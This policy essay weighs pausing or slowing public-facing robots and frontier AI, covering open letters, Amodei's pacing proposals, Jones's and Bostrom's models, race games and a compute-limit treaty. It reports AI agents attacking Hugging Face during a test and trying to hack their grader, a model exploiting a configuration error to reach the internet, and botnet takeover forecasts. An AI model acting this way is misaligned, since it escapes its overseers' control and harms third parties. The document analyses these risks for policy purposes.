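The hardest problem is that nobody can assign a probability to a harm nobody has thought of. Sometimes it helps to use the rule in reverse and ask how likely the harm would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. With a benefit of $4 million, a loss of $200 million and a 50% chance of learning the truth, the threshold is a probability of about 3.8%. A regulator may be able to judge whether the risk is above or below that without estimating it exactly. But this still requires rough estimates of the loss and the chance of learning the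 truth, and for a harm nobody has identified, even those are guesses.

Collingridge's own remedy does not require guessing at unforeseen harms. He wanted society to choose technologies that are easy to correct, whatever turns out to be wrong with them. According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured technologies with many small units rather than a few large ones, low fixed costs, and mistakes that people can find and fix quickly. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

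Delivery carts do well by these standards. They are small and cheap, they use existing pavements, and a city can remove them quickly. Robotaxis do well at first, but they do worse if passengers sell their cars and human taxi drivers leave the trade, because suspending the service would then strand people. Keeping some other way to get around is therefore worth paying for, even if robotaxis are safer.

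Collingridge's list misses lasting effects on users. Talking toys are small, cheap and easy to take off the shelves, but they may have a lasting effect on children. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not saying how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could influence the decision.

Because some harms can't be foreseen, it makes sense to require that every robot that deals with the public can be stopped. Regulators could require a company to show, before it starts operating, that it can shut down its whole fleet within an hour and remove it from the streets within a day. They could require a deposit to cover the removal if the company goes bankrupt. They could also require toy makers to offer a switch that turns off the chatbot but leaves the toy working, as Miko now does, so that a parent who notices something wrong doesn't have to take the whole toy away.

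## The case for and against slowing frontier AI

Off switches, deposits and small pilots work for delivery carts because people can remove the carts. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the head of a leading AI company have argued that people may not be able to withdraw frontier AI in the same way, and that its makers should slow down before they lose control of it. Their proposals differ, so an argument against one may not apply to another.

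### What people have asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known request for a pause in March 2023. In its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), more than 31,000 signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The request didn't cover all AI research, as the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signers wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" but didn't say what should happen if nobody had agreed on the protocols after six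 months.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition with no fixed time limit. Its signers, more than 134,000 by 2026, wanted the prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus, which works rather like drug approval, but not the one about public support, because regulators don't poll people before they approve a drug.

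In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is like requiring a robot company to fit an off switch before anybody needs it. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the key sentence, which is about pacing "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do the research behind the next ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

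Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and outside evaluators to work inside the companies to confirm that they had done so. After that, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then governments to seek a global agreement.

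Amodei, who has perhaps the most influence over the debate, supports a slowdown but opposes a pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI improving AI in a continuing loop), and pacing of the frontier.

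### Why slow down

Supporters argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. Amodei's main evidence is an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

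The incident is good evidence that a leading company failed to contain its own models. The forecast is weaker evidence, since Amodei gives no calculation for it and runs a company that benefits when people think its products are powerful. Careless security could have caused the incident, and a company can fix that without slowing anything else. But Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents, and both companies had strong reasons to avoid them.

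If AI helps to build better AI, development could speed up and leave less time for safety testing. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation helps researchers develop the next in three-quarters of the time. The first four generations then take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If outside testers need three months with each model, testing takes up a quarter of the first period but well over half of the fourth, and a company in a hurry will want to cut it short. Better AI could also speed up testing, so this pressure isn't inevitable. It depends on how much of the safety work still needs people to read, think and argue.

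Loss of control might also be irreversible. A model that had copied itself onto computers around the world couldn't be recalled like a faulty car, and human extinction would be permanent. That possibility gives waiting extra value, because a government that slows down now can still speed up later.

Finally, institutions need time. The 2023 letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Amodei adds that society needs time to decide how it wants to use the technology. Glendale took nearly six months to write rules for 60 delivery carts, so the letter's proposed six-month pause looks short for all of that.

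Slowing helps only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 request "made little sense" for this reason. Models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the pause rule used earlier for robots, he is claiming q, the chance that waiting settles the question or fixes the problem, was close to zero in 2023 and is now substantial.

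He is probably right about laboratory research. But much of what the signers of the 2023 letter wanted was institutional, such as a regulator and liability laws, and creating those did not require a stronger model.

### Objections and replies

Medical progress is the most serious thing a slowdown could delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of everyone alive.

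If advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, 0.76% of the people now living would die because of a year's delay. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than roughly 0.76 percentage points. The delay would actually cause fewer deaths than this, because no technology would prevent every death at once, and Bostrom notes that new medicines need long trials. Researchers could also keep using existing models to develop drugs during a slowdown at the frontier. Supporters of slowing can therefore accept that delay would cause some deaths and still believe that it would prevent more. Neither side can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk.

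The same objection applies to economic gains, and there is also the question of who would get them. One signer of the 2025 statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless the world agrees to develop superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

A pause could also end in a burst of progress. While training stops, chip makers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so the first models after the pause could be much more capable than the last ones before it. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people wouldn't have had a chance to get used to the models in between. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, the next model could use 1.4 times as much as the last after a six-month pause, and eight times as much after a three-year pause. This is therefore a strong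 objection to a long halt on training but a weak one to a six-month halt. It hardly applies to Amodei's slowdown, in which companies keep releasing models. A government could also end a pause gradually, for example by allowing each new model at most twice the computing power of the one before, although that wouldn't limit the gains from better methods.

Others suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's own position gives these suspicions some support. He wrote that developers need not lose their commercial advantage by coordinating their pace. He also wants rival companies to agree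 on limits to their progress, which would be illegal in most industries, and he accepts that they would need government support.

Supporters of a limit reply that capping the most capable models restrains the leaders first. Companies behind them can keep catching up until they reach the limit, so the leaders' advantage should shrink. This holds only if the government sets the limit, applies it to capability, and doesn't load small companies with paperwork that large ones can handle. A limit that rivals negotiated among themselves would deserve suspicion.

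The last objection is that time alone doesn't make people wiser. Bostrom lists ways to waste a pause. It could come too early, look pointless, and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Officials could produce "safety theater" that adds paperwork without reducing risk. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. A pause might also never end, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

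These are good reasons to reject a vague pause, but weaker reasons to reject one with a stated purpose, because a government can name in advance the tests and studies it is waiting for and let the restriction lapse if nobody has carried them out. The 2023 letter listed work to be done but made no one responsible for it. The cold-water problem applies more strongly to the 2025 statement, because scientists rarely reach a broad consensus on anything this uncertain, and nobody has said who would decide that they had.

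### Jones on how much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford and a senior fellow at its institute SIEPR, tried to work out when the gains from AI would justify a risk of extinction. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise* recounts that he started with a back-of-the-envelope calculation and was surprised by the result. The full version is in his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

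He assumes that AI would make consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it, and should stop when:

v = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods.

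If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the point.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ (gamma), which economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

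The table shows Jones's results. The last two columns give the largest risk worth taking in a second version of the model, in which society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Largest one-off risk worth taking | Same, if AI doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 57% |
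| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

(In the last two columns, the top row uses a γ of 1.01.)

If γ is 1, the model implies that a one-in-three chance of ending humanity is worth taking in exchange for great wealth. Economists mostly use values above 1, and Jones finds the implications of a γ of 1 unappealing when AI brings limitless wealth.

At a γ of 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk. On the model's scale, an average American's life today is worth 6 and an infinitely rich one is worth 7. Someone with the first life would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get the second. Because people would grow 2% richer each year even without AI, the largest acceptable risk falls by half, to about 7%.

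Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than greater wealth does. Jones explains that years of life are "in the same units" as that risk, so they don't lose value as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate and life expectancy rose from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would be over 25% even at a γ of 3.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction destroys so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one example, since every later generation would live longer too. That example assumes a population that grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

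The model is a poor guide to whether to slow AI, because it leaves out the main reason to do so, which is to give safety work time to lower the risk. Jones acknowledges that such a delay may be best, and that his calculation applies only once nobody can lower the risk further. He has since written about how much to spend on reducing the risk, according to his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for that part and said that, with the code corrected, a pause is worthwhile for some settings.

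Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild, should accept less risk than the table shows.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the risk widely known, focuses on timing in his 2026 paper. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately counts only people already alive.

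He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

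(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, his formula would put the limit at 33%.

A more useful version of the model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Everyone faces a yearly death rate m₀ of 1 in 40 before the launch and m₁ of 1 in 1,400 after it. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r. The best time to wait is:

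t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. In plain terms, people should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more lives than ordinary death takes. Putting some values into the formula gives:

| Chance of catastrophe now | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
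| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

In the first column, the risk falls so slowly that people would die waiting for little improvement. In the last column, it falls so quickly that a few years are enough. Bostrom finds long waits worthwhile only when the risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. The recommended wait is longer if people care less about the distant future. Discounting later years by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the middle cell from 8 months to 2.6 years.

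One simplification in the formula shortens the waits it gives. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die every year. The actual rate, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is 0.76%. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the middle cell from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older. Even so, fewer people would die during a wait in the near term than the model assumes.

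Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects it to improve fastest just after companies have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, he recommends launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This is close to the test-based pauses that suit toys and humanoids.

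The largest omission from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations, which he left for later work. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely and future people counted. He doesn't draw any policy conclusion from the new paper, and when he posted it online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read it as an argument for racing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

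That reading is a bit unfair, since Bostrom recommends slowing down near the end of development. He and Amodei both want the extra time to come when there is a powerful system to study, and they differ mainly over whether that time has come. Amodei thinks today's models already teach researchers a great deal about how dangerous AI behaves. If he is right, some of the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects is possible now, and a slowdown of a year or two would be a reasonable way to make it. If today's models turn out to be poor guides to later ones, slowing now would use up goodwill needed for a later pause.

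### Do the robot arguments carry over?

The arguments for pausing public-facing robots lead to a stronger conclusion when they apply to frontier AI, but they come with much poorer evidence.

Robots usually cause local harm. A falling humanoid can injure whoever is beside it, and its owner can then take it away. People fear that frontier AI could cause global harm that might be permanent. A model that escaped from a single laboratory could do as much damage as one that everybody used, so a small pilot would not limit the loss. It makes more sense to test the most dangerous AI in secure laboratories before release, although the Hugging Face attack is disturbing partly because it began in a test.

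The argument from safety records doesn't carry over from robots to superintelligence. Opponents of a robotaxi suspension can point to 50 million miles of driving and say how many crashes a pause would add. Engineers can cut a humanoid robot's power a thousand times and count the injuries to a dummy. Neither side has a comparable record for superintelligence, and nobody can measure the risk of extinction through repeated trials, so Jones and Bostrom both had to assume their numbers.

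The argument from consent applies to advanced AI almost unchanged. The demand for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence is Kassakhian's complaint about Glendale's pavements on a much larger scale. It is stronger for superintelligence, because a pedestrian can at least cross the street to avoid a robot. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own poll found 64% agreement with the 2025 statement and 5% support for the status quo. Campaigners' polls call for some caution, but even a generous correction would leave the status quo with few supporters. Such a poll can't settle who would vote, since a decision by one country's voters would still affect everyone else.

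A limit on frontier models would probably delay some improvements in robots too, including better recognition of people in their way. The delay may be modest, because robot makers are short of movement data as well as capable models. The limit also would not protect anyone from robots already on sale. FoloToy's bear ran on GPT-4o, so a slowdown that left existing models alone would not have stopped its sale. Addressing parents' worries about the bear requires a rule about toys, whatever governments decide about superintelligence.

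## The argument that a pause is impractical

Some people who worry about robots or AI still reject a pause because they think it couldn't work. In The Hill's *There’s no such thing as pausing AI research* (2023), Andy Patel, a researcher at the security company WithSecure, made that case against that year's open letter. He called the pause "impractical" and wrote that technology would progress even if the whole world agreed to halt AI research. He also expected people to be no better informed after six months if OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret.

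Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Rivals will not stop.
2. Nobody can define the paused activity precisely enough.
3. Nobody can check who is complying.
4. A pause that leaks is worse than none.
5. A pause ends with nothing learned.

A pause will be incomplete if rivals continue, or if nobody can define the paused activity or check who is doing it. This is a reason against pausing only if an incomplete pause is worse than none, and people who make the argument rarely defend that step. The claim that nobody learns anything during a pause is a separate objection, because it would apply even if everyone complied.

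A pause is impractical if it would fail even after the people with the power to order it had done so. If it would work but those people don't want it, it is only unlikely. Glendale's moratorium on delivery robots became very unlikely once the council chose a pilot instead, but the city could have enforced it easily because the carts drive around in plain view. Saying only that a pause is politically unlikely gives no reason to oppose it.

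### Robots: permits, shops and roads

A city or state can halt public-facing robots without its rivals' agreement. Companies need public streets for delivery carts and robotaxis, and shops or websites to sell robot toys, and authorities already have power over those. A council's halt binds every cart company at once, so none can get ahead of the others by continuing to operate. Carts allowed in the next town don't crowd the pavements of the town that refused them, and a town gains no advantage by having them first.

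It is easier to define the activity being paused with permits than with sales. When California barred Waymo from freeways, officials only had to name one company's driverless cars and one kind of road, not define what makes a robotaxi dangerous in general. Lawmakers writing a sales ban have to describe every product it covers, so a toy that forgets each conversation might escape California's moratorium. They can close this gap, but the maker may sell many toys before they do.

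Compliance with a pause would be easier to check in some places than in others. Anyone can see a robot cart on a pavement, and an inspector can buy a toy and talk to it. Toys posted from abroad are harder to catch, and robots already in people's homes are harder still.

A robot pause that some people evade would still rarely be worse than no pause. Suppose a sales ban removes 80% of chatbot toys from a state and the other 20% still arrive by post. Those toys would have to be five times as harmful as the average toy before the ban to leave children no better off. They may well be somewhat more harmful, since careful makers are the most likely to obey the law, but a fivefold difference is a large assumption.

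The people who write a pause determine whether anyone learns from it. China combined its freeze on robotaxi licences with a safety review, and California's legislators could add a study to SB 867 with one paragraph and some funding.

### China's export licences and the national race

National governments have a better reason than towns to worry about rivals. A country that held its robot makers back could lose an industry with military uses, and China's export licences suggest that Beijing sees robots as militarily useful. According to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), from 29 December 2026 exporters need a licence for any walking robot that meets one of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kg with its load and batteries, moving at 20 km/h, travelling 15 km or climbing over a 30 cm obstacle.

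The rules also cover very powerful joints, four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands and navigation. One-legged and two-legged robots mostly fall outside the hardware rule. A Chinese company can therefore probably still export a humanoid freely, but not the software or know-how for building one.

China's commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation as reasons for its export controls, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) reports that shares in Unitree fell, so investors may have expected lost sales anyway.

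The licences are evidence of a race, but they slow other countries' access to Chinese technology and leave Chinese companies free to build and use robots at home. Two days after the announcement, China's industry ministry proposed its ethics standard for humanoids, Global Times reported. Beijing evidently doesn't think that rules for robots that deal with its own public will make it lose the lead, although a standard is milder than a pause.

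The licences also count against the claim that nobody can define the activity. Inspectors could check most of the criteria for walking robots with a scale, a stopwatch and a tape measure. But one criterion, as Global Times reports it, is radio or satellite communication, which almost any modern robot could meet.

A pause on humanoids in homes and crowds could still harm a country's robot industry, because shows and guiding are the main market for humanoids and that income helps makers pay for better robots. A pause limited to heavy walking robots would do much less harm, since it would still allow the small ones that many shows use. If the pause also covered imports, domestic makers wouldn't lose their customers at home to foreign rivals.

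### The AI race as a two-player game

The race argument is much stronger for frontier AI than for robots, because a lead may be worth a great deal and a city cannot keep frontier AI out by closing roads. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps to show when the argument holds.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one races alone, it wins a prize worth W, but with chance r it causes a disaster that costs it C. Breaking the pause is therefore worth W − r·C, and neither side gains by doing so when:

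r·C ≥ W

If the prize is worth 10 and the harm from a disaster is 100, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster. Above that, a selfish country would keep to the pause as long as the other country did.

The remaining payoffs depend on three assumptions: two racers are equally likely to win, a disaster hits both countries whoever causes it, and a second racer doesn't make a disaster more likely. If both countries race, each gets W/2 − r·C. A country that pauses while the other races gets −r·C.

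| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Where self-interest leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 3 | −2 | Both race, and both prefer that to a mutual pause |
| 8% | 2 | −3 | −8 | Both race, although both would prefer a mutual pause |
| 15% | −5 | −10 | −15 | A mutual pause holds, but so does a mutual race |

People who call a pause hopeless usually have in mind something like the 8% row, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, by contrast, neither country wants to break a mutual pause, but a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too, because −10 is better than −15. A pause is then workable if the two countries trust each other and unlikely otherwise.

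These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the disaster were a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 1%, and if the prize were worth 50, it would be 50%. Each government's beliefs also matter. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 15% and the other thinks it is 2%, the second will break the pause.

### When would a country keep to a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of this game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In it, one country may be ahead, the loser may share some of the winner's benefits, and nobody is sure how much capability superintelligence requires. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. They measure C against the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

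Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally advanced countries:

| Assumptions | C needed for a mutual pause to hold | C needed for pausing alone to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause holds if each trusts the other. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues call the middle range "Trust", which works like the 15% row in the simple game.

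A gap between the countries makes the one behind less willing to keep a pause. By the same formulas, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike never gains by breaking a mutual pause, but its rival does unless C is at least 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause even if its rival did not, and the rival would race to overtake it. If American companies are ahead, as most people in this debate assume, China would be harder to persuade than the United States.

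Human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, so the threshold of 1.6 seems easy to meet, but it is that low because the model makes pausing attractive by assumption. When both countries "pause" in the model, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and there is no risk, so cheating only raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. A real pause might last decades and might not make AI safe, so it would be worth less and the true thresholds would be higher.

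Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model has only two countries, which choose only once, and the researchers expect that more countries would leave less room for a pause. Real governments also face elections, which reward short-term decisions. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause.

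They also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing the letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. This is their weakest evidence, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and signing a declaration requires little of a government. They accept that competition still dominates.

### Finding the chips

Countries that don't trust each other could still pause if they could inspect each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, drafted a treaty for that purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and run its council.

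The treaty sets its limits by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though people could go on using existing models.

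OpenAI would rather measure a model's ability than count operations. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Counting operations is a cruder measure, but it is easier for an inspector to check.

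To enforce the limit, countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep large groups of them in monitored sites. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these sites. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, and about a week to reach 10²², the level that requires approval.

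Investigators would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so it is much easier to find than most kinds of research.

The plan gets harder to enforce with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²² after eight or nine years. Patel similarly predicted that people would eventually build powerful AI in their garages. This limits how long a pause on training could last by itself, but it could still bring a delay of several years.

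The treaty would therefore restrict research as well, with exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor them. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because small research groups use too little electricity to be easily detected that way, and the line between forbidden research and ordinary computer science would be hard to draw.

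Inspectors would also see commercial secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept both drawbacks. They believe the treaty would have worked if countries had adopted it when it was written, but that nobody had the political will to do so. It becomes less practical each year as methods improve and chips spread more widely.

### Would a leaky AI pause be worse than none?

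If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones may build superintelligence first. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is the best argument for premise 4, but it depends on how much of a lead the careful developers would give up.

Suppose the leader's AI would cause a disaster 10% of the time and its careless rival's would 20% of the time. If the leader has a 90% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 11% (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20). A pause might let the leader cut its own risk to 6%. If it still finished first 80% of the time, the overall risk would fall to 8.8%. If it finished first only half the time, the overall risk would rise to 13%. The pause reduces the overall risk as long as the leader keeps more than about a 64% chance of finishing first. A short pause can therefore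 make a disaster less likely, but a long one might not.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

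A company's closest rivals are in its own country, where one law could bind them all. A private agreement between them might count as collusion, and according to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a way to limit the damage from a leak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would then have lost the months spent negotiating. That loss matters when the lead is under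 a year, so the negotiators would need a deadline.

### The 2023 letter and the pauses of 2026

No leading laboratory stopped for six months in response to the 2023 letter, and many signatories had never expected one to. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at MIT. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. None of the interviewees was strongly confident that the pause was realistic. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he had disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

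They signed for other reasons, such as getting the attention of regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and includes only signatories who chose to reply, but it suggests that people can sign a call for a pause without expecting one to happen.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust one another to stop. According to Silk's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (2023), the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also thought a halt was impractical because companies and countries were competing. These are reasons to doubt a voluntary pause more than a compulsory one, since inspections or a law that bound everyone could change what companies do.

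Anthropic's policy later moved in the direction Kuipers described. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the following months without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

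In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei, the company's CEO, says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and better alignment. A model is aligned if it reliably does what its makers intend.

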